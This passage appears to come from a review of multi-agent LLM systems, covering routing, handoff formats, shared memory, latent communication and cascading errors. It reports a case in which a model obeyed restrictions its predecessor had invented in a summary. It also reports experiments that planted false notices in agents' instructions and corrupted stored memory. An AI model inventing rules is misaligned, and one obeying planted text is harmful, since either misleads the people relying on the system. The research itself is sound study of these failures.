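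OWL was also the only baseline that Ren and colleagues ran. They compare their design with GPTSwarm, MasRouter and Puppeteer only in a list of features. They ran OWL themselves, and six of the eight authors list Coral Protocol, whose toolkit the system uses, as an affiliation. To make the test fairer, they used OWL's public code, gave both systems nearly the same roles, and raised OWL's replanning limit from two attempts to three to match the original OWL paper. Still, a replication by a group with no connection to either system would be more convincing.

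### When fixed rules are enough

Fixed rules suit a system that answers many similar questions. No model has to read the history to choose the next agent, so routing takes almost no compute. The same state always leads to the same next step, and a tester can write a case for every rule. An orchestrator that chooses among four workers can produce 256 different sequences in four steps, and the wording of its instructions can vary too. A tester can sample these sequences but would struggle to cover them all.

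Routing rules and orchestrators can both send information to the wrong place. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists misrouted messages, hallucinated facts and incorrect tool calls among the local errors that can spread through a multi-agent system. A faulty rule misroutes every matching case, so an engineer can reproduce the error and correct the rule. An orchestrator's mistake can be harder to reproduce because the orchestrator may handle a nearly identical case correctly.

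Run-time control is more useful when the next step depends on what a search returns. In *Gradientsys*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced their scheduler's loop of reasoning and action with a single planning step, and accuracy on GAIA fell from 24.1% to 12%. This is weak evidence, partly because two of the five authors work for the company behind the system. The paper also reports 24.1% on the full benchmark but 75.8% on a sample of 33 tasks, which is hard to reconcile.

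The two approaches can work together. A program can check for an empty birth-date field with very little computation, and a model can handle the cases that no rule covers. The best mix depends on how often such cases occur. Ren and colleagues chose general-purpose tasks because they expected more surprises there, and they leave specialized tasks to future work. A company that answers a few kinds of question about its own product catalogue would see fewer surprises, so a well-tested workflow might do as well as an orchestrator and cost less.

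### Routing everything through one agent

When every message goes through the orchestrator, it can see the whole run, detect when two workers contradict each other, and fix one instruction without restarting the task. In the weaker-worker setting, Ren and colleagues' system used fewer tokens than OWL on tasks that used more than about 600,000 tokens. They attribute the difference to repeating less work.

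The arrangement also makes every worker dependent on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator tells the second agent to find Ana Keller's birth year but leaves out that she is an architect, the second agent can't ask the first which Ana Keller it meant. The orchestrator can also become less accurate as its context grows with every exchange.

Ren and colleagues' orchestrator has no search or document tools, so it evaluates the workers' reports without opening the sources. It could detect that birth dates were missing from the list, but to find that a birth year belonged to the swimmer instead of the architect, it would have had to flag a possible error and ask another agent to check.

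The GAIA test doesn't measure this risk, because the orchestrator used the strong model in both settings. A third setting, with a weak orchestrator and strong workers, would show how much the system depends on the orchestrator.

One GPTSwarm run in Zhang and colleagues' retest shows the danger of depending on one path. The six agents formed a chain, and GPTSwarm removed a few links at a point that the information had to pass through. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell from 93.8% to 7.5%. In a star, all information must also pass through one point, the orchestrator, although this failure came from missing links in a chain rather than an orchestrator's mistake.

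A system can come to depend on a few agents even when no rule requires it. During training, Puppeteer's orchestrator sent more and more of the work through a small group of agents, especially when the pool contained large models. Dang and colleagues see this as a sign of efficient teamwork, but it also means that the final answer depends more on those few agents.

If workers could write to one another, they would depend less on the orchestrator. The agent searching for the biography could ask the first agent directly whether Keller designed the original building or the later wing. But the orchestrator would no longer see every message, and it could miss a mistake that two workers had agreed on.

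## In what form should findings pass between agents?

The designer of a multi-agent system has to choose a form for the agents' messages, whether the agents report to an orchestrator or write to one another directly. The five main forms differ in what reaches the next agent and in who has to do the extra work.

| Form | What is kept | What is lost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything earlier agents wrote | Nothing, though a model may overlook details in a long text | Every later agent, which has to read it all |
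| Summary | The main findings | Details, doubts and sources that the writer left out | Mostly the sender, which writes it |
| Structured message | Whatever the fields ask for | Anything that has no field | The sender, and the designer who chooses the fields |
| Shared store | Everything agents write to it | Whatever a reader never looks up | The reader, at each lookup |
| Internal model states | The sender's own representation of what it read | Readability for people, and usually for other models | The receiver, in memory |

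### Full transcripts and short summaries

The simplest handoff gives each agent everything that the agents before it wrote. Nobody has to decide in advance what matters, but the amount of reading grows quickly. If five agents work in a chain and each writes 2,000 tokens, the second reads 2,000, the third 4,000, the fourth 6,000 and the fifth 8,000, which makes 20,000 in all. In general, *n* agents that each write *w* tokens read

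$$w \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens between them, so ten agents would read 90,000.

If each agent passes on a 200-token summary instead, the five agents read only 2,000 tokens. Writing the summaries adds computation, and a token takes more computation to write than to read. In *Learning What to Retain*, Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) count a written token as a little over three read tokens. The four summaries that other agents read contain 800 tokens, so at that rate writing them is equivalent to reading about 2,700. The total is then equivalent to reading about 4,700 tokens, still less than a quarter of 20,000.

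Systems differ on whether a "full transcript" includes an agent's earlier reasoning or only its tool calls and their results. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) reports that this choice alone measurably changes an agent's performance, and that researchers have no standard way to describe it.

### What summaries lose

Suppose the first agent notes that a different architect designed the museum's 2009 wing. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping this caveat, the chance that it remains after four summaries in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

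In real chains of agents, some details survive better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each to share the important parts with the next agent. Of 26 marked details, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. If each detail had a constant 90% chance of surviving each step, almost nothing would have been left by the end. Names and places tended to persist, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. A caveat may therefore be less likely to survive than the claim it qualifies.

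*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found much smaller losses. Each brief contained twelve facts and passed through six handoffs in one of five formats, from free prose to JSON, which uses labelled fields. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept 61% to 82%.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, while Zeng asked for the complete brief, so Zeng's models had to copy facts but not choose among them. A short summary has to leave things out, but the agent writing it can be told what to keep. In Zeng's test, when the strong model was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, its messages preserved all the facts in 143 tokens. JSON preserved 99.8% of the facts and took 194 tokens.

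Repeated summarizing loses more information than summarizing once. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares the two using six models, all of which lost knowledge at handoffs. Most of the loss occurred when each note was based on the previous one, and a note written from the full record recovered most of it. In the example above, a fourth summary written from the original findings would keep the caveat with probability 0.9 instead of 0.66. But the system would have to store those findings, and the agent writing the summary would have to reread them.

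A summary can also add claims that were not in the original. When an agent's context fills up, programs such as Claude Code and Codex have the model summarize its history and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites a case from OpenAI's training runs in which the model followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. A designer can reduce this risk by copying permissions and prohibitions word for word from the original instructions.

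### TalkHier: a message in three parts

A structured message has fields that the sender must fill. In TalkHier, a system from Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, a communication from agent *i* to agent *j* at step *t* has three parts:

$$c_{ij}^{(t)} = \big(M_{ij}^{(t)},\ B_{ij}^{(t)},\ I_{ij}^{(t)}\big)$$

*M* is the message itself, usually an instruction. *B* is the background, meaning the problem and the decisions so far. *I* is the intermediate output, the work that the sender wants to pass on. For the museum question, the handoff to the second agent could be:

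- Message: Find the year in which Ana Keller was born.
- Background: The user wants the birth year of the architect of museum M's original building. A different architect designed the 2009 wing.
- Intermediate output: The museum's page names Ana Keller as the architect of the 1974 building.

The background lets the second agent reject the swimmer's page. The agent leaves the background out of its reply to its supervisor, because the supervisor already has it.

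Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, using GPT-4o on exam questions about moral scenarios, college physics and machine learning:

| Messages between agents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 87.21% |
| Ordinary text | 84.43% |
| No intermediate output | 82.55% |
| No background or intermediate output | 82.25% |
| No background | 78.30% |

The structured format scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary text, but a structured message with a part missing scored lower than ordinary text, so the content of the fields seems to matter more than the layout. The results are noisy, since leaving out the background alone lowered scores more than leaving out both parts. Two of the three subjects have only about 100 questions each, but each counts as much in the average as the third, which is much larger. The system also used a lot of tokens, 40,000 to 48,300 per question, partly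 because a separate team of agents evaluates each answer.

Weak models may have trouble with structured formats. When Zeng's 1.5-billion-parameter model first converted a brief to JSON, it kept 80% of the facts, compared with 96% in prose when told to be exact. Over the next five handoffs, JSON lost another 4.7 points and prose lost 14.5, so prose finished only slightly ahead. JSON's fixed fields may give each fact a stable place from which the next agent can copy it, but they don't ensure that the fact is correct. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

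### Shared stores

Agents can also leave findings in a common store for others to read. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, describe stores in which each entry is labelled with who added it, when, and its data type. Some systems divide the store by topic, so that each agent follows only the parts relevant to its job. Others put a short reference in an agent's context and leave the document outside, so a long report takes one line until an agent opens it.

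A shared store can preserve the original text while adding little work for agents that don't need it. But an agent can miss text it needs if nothing indicates that the text is there. If the first agent files the note about the 2009 wing under the museum's history, little would direct an agent searching for Ana Keller's biography to it. The store also fills with repeated and outdated entries unless something controls what goes in.

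### Gated-Memory Routing

Rajib and colleagues trained a program, which they call a router, to control both what enters a shared memory and what each agent reads from it. The language models that do the work stay unchanged. A run starts with the question *q* and an empty memory, and each step *t* proceeds as follows:

1. The router chooses a role. It turns the question and the memory into a vector $\mathbf{c}_t$, compares this with a vector for each available role, such as critic or mathematician, and favours the closest matches.
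2. It chooses a model for that role in a similar way, from five open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.
3. The retrieval gate considers each record in memory separately and estimates how likely this role and model are to need it. It then makes a random yes-or-no draw with that probability, so an agent can receive every record or none.
4. The agent reads the question and the chosen records and writes a response.
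5. The write gate decides whether the response enters the memory.
6. The halting controller reads the updated memory and decides whether to stop. After six steps the run ends in any case.

A final model then writes the answer from the records in memory.

The write gate favours responses that are relevant and new. It gives a response with embedding $\mathbf{y}_t$ the score

$$\omega_t = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{y}_t, \mathbf{c}_t) - (1-\lambda)\max_j \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{y}_t, \mathbf{y}_j)$$

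where sim is a learned measure of similarity, the $\mathbf{y}_j$ are the embeddings of responses already in memory, and $\lambda$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. A higher score makes writing more likely. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and a response has a relevance of 0.8, it scores 0.40 when its closest match in memory has a similarity of 0.2, and only 0.12 when the similarity is 0.9.

This rule could cause a retrieval system to lose useful findings. A second biography that confirms Keller's year of birth would look redundant, although independent confirmation is valuable. A correction from 1931 to 1932 would also closely resemble the record it corrects, so the gate might discard it.

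Rajib and colleagues trained the router with a variant of GRPO that compares six attempts at each question, scoring each attempt on correctness minus a weighted cost. On five sets of mathematics, programming and exam questions, the system averaged 77.73%, compared with 75.29% for Puppeteer using the 32-billion-parameter model at every step and 74.27% for MasRouter. When the researchers trained each system three more times, the lead over Puppeteer was 2.1 points.

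Cost here means tokens weighted by the size of the model that handled them. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the system cost 31.9% less than Puppeteer and 43.9% less than MasRouter. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, it cost 42% less than MasRouter but 32% more than Puppeteer. Other versions of the system help to show where the savings come from:

| Version | GSM-Hard accuracy | GSM-Hard cost | HumanEval accuracy | HumanEval cost |
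|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated memory | 70.55% | 0.587 | 89.84% | 0.032 |
| Full history | 70.27% | 0.985 | 89.06% | 0.068 |
| No write gate | 66.67% | 0.621 | 84.38% | 0.037 |
| No retrieval gate | 69.22% | 0.488 | 85.94% | 0.034 |
| Neither gate | 67.99% | 0.447 | 83.59% | 0.033 |
| No early halting | 70.08% | 0.840 | 86.72% | 0.086 |

Gated memory cost 40% to 53% less than full history and was about as accurate, with differences smaller than the variation between training runs. The gates mainly helped accuracy. Most of the saving seems to come from stopping early, since removing both gates hardly changed the cost on HumanEval and lowered it on GSM-Hard.

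These tests put little strain on the memory. On GSM-Hard, the system took an average of 2.9 steps and stored 39.6% of the responses, or about 1.2 records per question. The averages for HumanEval and MBPP, another programming set, also work out to about 1.2. None of the five test sets measures document search, where an agent might have to choose among dozens of findings from different sources.

### Passing internal states

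Agents can also exchange information without writing text. As a language model processes text, it computes a key vector and a value vector for every token at each layer. The software keeps these vectors in a KV cache, which the model uses when it generates later tokens. If two agents run on the same model, the second can load the first's cache and continue from there.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a system called LatentMAS. Instead of writing its reasoning, each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. On nine sets of mathematics, science, commonsense and programming problems, the paper reports average accuracy gains over text messages of 2.8% when the agents formed a chain and 4.6% when specialists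 reported to a summarizer. These seem to be relative gains, because the individual results for the chain show an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points. The system also ran at least four times as fast as with text messages and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens.

Those problems are short, whereas retrieval agents may read long documents. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* that passing whole caches puts all the documents back into one context. With Qwen 3 8B, the cache takes 144 KiB per token, so agents that had read 120,000 tokens between them would send about 16 GiB. In their tests with this model, whole caches never left the receiver enough room to answer.

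Rossi and colleagues' method, CacheBack, sends only part of what the sender has read. The receiver supplies a query, and the sender's model uses it to calculate an attention score for each position in its text. The program then sends one vector for each of the highest-scoring positions, which the receiver processes as input. The researchers tested this on 50 questions that require several Wikipedia articles, with three agents reading and a fourth answering. Sending a quarter of the positions gave 55.3% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for written reports. The median time to an answer fell from 612 seconds to 192, with all 50 questions running at once.

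The gain may come less from avoiding text than from sending more of the source. A quarter of 120,000 tokens is 30,000, far more than a short report contains, and most of the selected positions correspond to words in the articles. CacheBack therefore works much like an agent that forwards excerpts instead of paraphrasing. A text system that forwarded the same excerpts might get some of the same gain.

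Accuracy depended heavily on the receiver's query. With one position in 16 sent, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when Rossi and colleagues replaced the query with an unrelated question. Knowing what the receiver needs could also help a sender choose what to include in a written message. In the museum example, the first agent is more likely to mention that Keller is an architect if it knows that the second agent will search for her biography.

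*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 methods of this kind, found that most require the sending and receiving agents to use the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a way to translate caches between different models. In one of the paper's two settings, this was more accurate than text on three benchmarks for all six model pairs tested. But commercial services generally don't give customers access to a model's cache. People also can't read the messages. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that produces text alongside the internal states, but this text only approximates what the next agent receives.

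### What the protocols standardize

Agents from different companies therefore usually exchange text or files, which must be in a format both sides can read. Hua and colleagues describe two solutions, which are to build a separate adapter for each pair of systems or to have every system use the same format. With separate adapters, ten systems that all communicate with one another would need 45.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how an AI application connects to tools and data sources. It specifies how a server lists what it offers and how the application requests it. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, standardizes how agents communicate with each other. It specifies how an agent publishes a description of its skills and how another agent sends it a task and receives messages and results.

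Neither protocol determines what is worth sending. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol can give an agent access to a source but doesn't determine whether the content is relevant, trustworthy or up to date, or how far to compress it. The same applies to Agent2Agent, since a reply can follow the protocol whether it contains only "1931" or the whole biography.

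### Source, date and degree of certainty

An agent that receives only "1931" can't tell where the year came from. If the message includes the source, the agent can open the page and check it, and can tell whether two other agents that report the same year found separate sources or read the same page. Including a date helps when sources conflict because something has changed, such as a museum's opening hours.

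Stating how certain a finding is helps the receiving agent decide whether to search again. Models are poor at estimating what they know, so a reason for doubt, such as "the biography never mentions the museum", is more useful than a bare "80% certain". The next agent can also use the reason to decide what to check.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's results suggest that agents will often drop this information unless something requires them to keep it. A designer could add fields for it, but the formats above mostly lack them. TalkHier has no separate field for a source or a degree of certainty. Gated-Memory Routing records the role and model that produced a response, but has no field for the document the response is based on.

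According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), an agent has to settle on one value to pass on something usable, even if it is unsure. If it doesn't pass on its doubt as well, later agents can treat that value as established. A structured field can make this worse, because "birth year: 1931" looks the same whether the agent confirmed that it had the right Ana Keller or guessed.

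## How does one agent's error become another agent's premise?

Suppose the first agent in the museum example confuses the two architects on the museum's page. It reports that the museum's architect is Tomas Lind, an invented name for the architect of the 2009 wing. The second agent searches for Lind, finds the right biography and reports that he was born in 1958. The third agent answers that the museum's architect was born in 1958 and cites both pages. Both pages are real and mention Lind, but the answer is wrong because Ana Keller designed the original building.

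### Sound steps from a false premise

The second agent was asked to find Lind's year of birth and did so correctly. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in solutions to math problems. They call a step a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, and an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but relies on an earlier false step. In these terms, the first agent's mistake is a native error and the third agent's conclusion is an accumulation error. The second agent's report is true, although the agent would not have looked up Lind without the false premise.

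*THOR* (2026) gives another example, the question "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?" If the first step returns someone connected to the films instead of the book's author, the later steps search for the wrong person's education, so the final answer is wrong even though each step follows from the one before.

Mishra and colleagues warn in their survey that once a false claim becomes part of a query, the search may return passages that appear to support it. For example, a search for "Tomas Lind museum M" would find articles about the 2009 wing, and an agent looking for confirmation could mistake them for evidence that Lind designed the museum.

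### Four routes into the chain

The survey's lead author has since classified the ways such a chain can begin. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, distinguishes four routes:

| Route | What goes wrong | In the museum example |
|---|---|---|
| False retrieval | A search returns a false document, and later steps build on it | A travel site credits Lind with the 1974 building |
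| Wrong inference | The evidence is right, but an agent draws the wrong conclusion from it | The museum's page names both architects, and the agent picks Lind |
| Corrupted context | Manipulated outside data enters an agent's memory and affects every later step | Someone has altered a stored note so that it names Lind |
| Uncertainty restated as certainty | One agent's guess becomes the next agent's fact | "Possibly Lind" becomes "Lind" |

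The example at the start of this section is a wrong inference. The categories overlap. False retrieval and corrupted context both start with false material and differ mainly in whether somebody manipulated it. Restating a guess as a fact can also occur alongside any of the other errors. An agent that picks Lind with some hesitation and leaves that out of its message has made two mistakes.

Mishra created test cases for lost uncertainty by deleting words such as "possibly" from agents' outputs. In ordinary use, an agent can drop the uncertainty by sending only the name. All the models tested for *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* were less overconfident when the message included a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

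Most of Mishra's experiments use planted errors, but a small pilot used 50 HotpotQA runs that had failed without them. Mishra's detector flagged 38 of these runs. On manual inspection, 34 of the 38 contained steps that were consistent with each other but led to a false result, and the other four contained unrelated errors. In the 12 runs that the detector did not flag, the error appeared only in the final step. So about two thirds of the 50 failures involved an error that later steps built on, though the sample is small and comes from a single set of questions.

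### Do step-by-step checks miss these errors?

Mishra argues that checking each step separately cannot find such chains. Let $c_i$ be the output of step $i$. A checker accepts the next output if the probability that it follows from $c_i$ is above some threshold $\tau$:

$$P(c_{i+1} \mid c_i) > \tau$$

The second agent returned Lind's year of birth, as requested, so its output passes. The third agent's answer follows from the two findings it received, so it passes too. Mishra presents this result as a lemma and concludes that per-step detection is "inherently insufficient".

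The lemma follows largely from Mishra's definition of a cascading hallucination, which requires each later output to be coherent with the one before it. If an output failed the check, the chain would not count as a cascade. The definition also requires the error to persist or grow. This excludes chains in which the error shrinks, which *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) includes in its model.

The argument also applies only to the steps after the error enters. When the first agent makes a wrong inference, its claim conflicts with its own input, so comparing "Lind designed the museum" with the museum's page could expose the mistake before the second agent starts work.

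More importantly, the argument covers only checks against the previous step. A checker can also compare each output with the original evidence. One component of Mishra's detector does this, using the top search result and a summary of the top three. By itself, it caught 61.2% of the errors planted in HotpotQA runs and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean runs.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a source check in a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent reads only the previous agent's output, so the reviewer never sees the filings. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, most of them by 15% to 40%.

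In one example, a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The writer attributes this increase, which did not happen, to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

With no checks between agents, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. A program that compared the researcher's figures with reference values at the first handoff flagged 75.4% of the false ones. A working system often would not have those reference values. But the program examined one step at a time, so checking single steps can work if the checker has information from outside the chain.

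Without that information, checking seems to get harder along the chain. GPT-4o, judging plausibility without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop to plain figures being turned into calculations and then prose. Part of the drop may be more harmless, because a judge can't flag a figure that is no longer there, and in their test without checks, nearly 40% of the false figures did not reach the final report.

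A checker can also track what each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models identify the premises of each step, check the step against only those premises, and mark any valid step with a false premise as an accumulation error. This raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points over reading the solution as one continuous text. They tested this on mathematics problems, where the premises are earlier lines of the same solution. In a multi-agent system, the premise may be in a message or document that the checker never receives.

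### A model of how an error spreads

The museum example has only three agents and one path. In larger groups that exchange messages for several rounds, a false claim can reach the same agent by several paths. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this spread the way epidemiologists model an infection.

They follow a single false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. The second museum agent's report doesn't repeat the claim, but the agent still counts because it looked up Lind only on the basis of that claim. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim in round $t$. Coverage is the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents.

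How a claim spreads depends on two probabilities, both measured per round. The adoption probability $\beta$ is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent with the claim drops it, for example because it checks a source or forgets.

Suppose agent $i$ reads agent $j$. The chance that $j$ has the claim and passes it on is $\beta s_j(t)$, so the chance that this doesn't happen is $1-\beta s_j(t)$. If the agents that $i$ reads act independently, the chance that at least one of them passes on the claim is

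$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} \big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ reads. In the next round, agent $i$ has the claim if it already had it and did not drop it, or if it lacked the claim and picked it up:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\,f_i(t)$$

The assumption that agents judge claims independently is a strong one, because two agents that run on the same language model are likely to judge a claim the same way. An agent that reads the claim from two others may also take their agreement as confirmation, so the second message could be more persuasive than the first.

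While few agents have the claim, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible. The chance of picking up the claim is then roughly $\beta$ times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, which gives

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\big]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}(t)$ lists the probabilities for all the agents and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $A$ describes the topology. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$, and 0 otherwise.

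How fast the error grows in this approximation depends on the spectral radius of $A$, written $\rho(A)$. If every agent starts with the number 1 and in each round replaces its number with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. Among three fully connected agents, each reads two others, so the numbers go 1, 2, 4, 8 and the radius is 2. Five fully connected agents have a radius of 4. A star with a hub and four workers has a radius of 2, because its numbers quadruple every two rounds. The radius can never exceed the largest number of agents that any one agent reads.

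The error multiplies by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, so it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

This is the standard threshold for an epidemic on a network, as given in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025).

For example, suppose three fully connected agents have $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$, the values Xie and colleagues estimated for a fully connected group of five. The growth factor is $1 - 0.025 + 0.37 \times 2$, or about 1.7. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of having the claim, the chance is about 1.7% after one round, 2.9% after two and 5.0% after three. Growth slows once most agents have the claim. If one of the three agents is certain to start with it, the full update rule gives coverage of 57% after one round, 75% after two and 86% after three.

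Agents correct themselves so rarely that the condition is very easy to meet. At a radius of 2, any $\beta$ above 0.0125 is enough. The condition would separate safer groups from riskier ones only if agents corrected themselves much more often.

### What the fitted values show

To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. Their tracer was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the codeword exactly. The spectral radii in this table follow from the wiring they describe:

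| Topology | Spectral radius | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with occasional links back | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82.3% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The radius of the chain with links back depends on chance, because each backward link had a 30% probability of existing.

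The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this isn't a demanding test because Xie and colleagues adjusted two numbers for each topology to match four values of the coverage. They also interpret $\beta$ as the susceptibility of the agents, separate from the effect of the topology. If that were right, $\beta$ should be similar in every row, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. One possible reason for the low value in the fully connected group is that messages from four neighbours are not four independent chances to adopt the claim, which would lower the fitted $\beta$.

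The codeword also limits what the recovery rates can show. It has no meaning, so an agent cannot notice that it is false or look up the right one. The values of $\delta$ near zero show that agents kept repeating a string, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would correct a wrong architect.

### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

The codeword reached 92% coverage in a one-way chain, although according to the growth condition an error should not spread there. The first agent reads no other agent's output, so its number in the summing procedure becomes 0 after one round. The second agent's number becomes 0 a round later, and after five rounds every number is 0. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and $\beta \times 0$ can't exceed $\delta$.

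The chain has no hidden link back to an earlier agent that would explain this by creating a loop and raising the radius. Xie and colleagues list its links in an appendix, and there are only four, each leading from one agent to the next, so the radius is 0.

The full update rule works for the chain. If the first agent starts with the claim, the fitted values give a coverage of 38% after one round, 57% after two, 75% after three and 93% after four. The growth condition fails because the spectral radius describes long-run growth, and an error in this chain has to cross only four links.

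*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) shows that in networks whose links run mostly in one direction, a small disturbance can grow strongly for a time even when the eigenvalues, from which the spectral radius is calculated, indicate that it will die out. The effect is strongest in networks with no loops, such as a chain. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) found that the spectral radius falls as more of a network's links become one-way. A low spectral radius can therefore reflect one-way links, and an error can still grow over the few rounds that a task lasts.

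The error in the chain would eventually fade, because once the first agent drops the claim, no other agent can pass it back. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average. For a pipeline that runs once, a more useful number is the chance that the error crosses all four links to the last of the five agents, which is $0.92^4$, or about 72%, with the fitted $\beta$.

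Even that figure is approximate, because Xie and colleagues fitted the chain by starting every agent at the coverage observed in the first round, instead of starting with one infected agent. The model's first agent reads no other agent's output, so its probability of infection can only fall from that starting value. The estimate of $\beta$ may partly compensate for the resulting mismatch.

### The same error in six frameworks

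Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks, with three or four agents in each. They edited one agent's standing instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain.

The topology affected how fast the notice spread more than it affected the outcome. In the two chain frameworks, LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents adopted the notice one after another. In the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, coverage jumped as soon as the coordinating agent adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where all the agents read a shared conversation, the notice had spread by the third message. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

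The chain frameworks are more densely connected than the five-agent chain in the fitting experiment. Each LangChain agent reads the output of every earlier agent, so the four agents have six links instead of three. MetaGPT's agents also read several earlier documents. An error can therefore reach later agents even if one agent in between leaves it out. Neither framework has links back to earlier agents, so the spectral radius is still 0 and the growth condition again fails.

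These near-total spread rates probably overstate the danger from an ordinary hallucination. The notice was written to look plausible and placed in an agent's instructions, which language models learn to follow. In separate tests of deliberate attacks, the share of runs with a corrupted result ranged from none to all, depending on the framework and on how the false claim was presented.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports much weaker spread. Six agents discussed 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds. In Jamshidi's model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when the sender is more confident or has a more influential position in the network, and less likely when the two agents disagree more. Without any defence, the reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of others each case infects, was 1.08. This isn't directly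 comparable with Xie and colleagues' growth factor, but it is only just above 1, the level below which an error would die out. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents already knew many of the answers and could disagree, whereas an agent has no prior knowledge with which to dispute a random codeword.

### Errors that start at a hub

Jamshidi found the highest reproduction number, 1.21, in networks where a few agents have most of the links. Xie and colleagues measured the effect of such hubs directly by planting the same error either in the coordinator of a star or in one of its workers:

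| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the coordinator | Infection rate, error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

In the museum example, if the orchestrator wrongly identified Lind as the museum's designer, it would send that premise to every worker. The same error by a worker could spread to the other workers only if the orchestrator accepted it.

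Xie and colleagues treat this result as support for their model, since the hub has the greatest weight in the early growth of an error. But the model predicts a much smaller final difference. Under the update rule, with the rates fitted to the star, an error starting at one worker should reach about 96% of a four-agent team after four rounds. The observed rates are below 25%, the share that the infected worker alone would make up. If the rate is a share of the team, as in the main experiment, then the worker often did not pass on the error or never got a turn.

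The most likely problem is that the model uses the same $\beta$ in both directions. Workers receive the coordinator's messages as instructions, while the coordinator receives the workers' messages as results to evaluate and may disregard them. A model with separate rates for instructions and reports would probably fit better. It would also fit the design of Ren and colleagues' orchestrator, which caught several of its workers' mistakes, but no other agent was assigned to check the orchestrator's own instructions.

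### Does a late correction cost more?

Xie and colleagues call a group's growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia." Once agents have used a false claim to choose sources, write code or set the criteria for a good answer, a correction conflicts with that work as well as with the original claim. In the museum example, correcting the name before the second agent starts means changing one message, while correcting it at the end means finding a new biography, year and citation.

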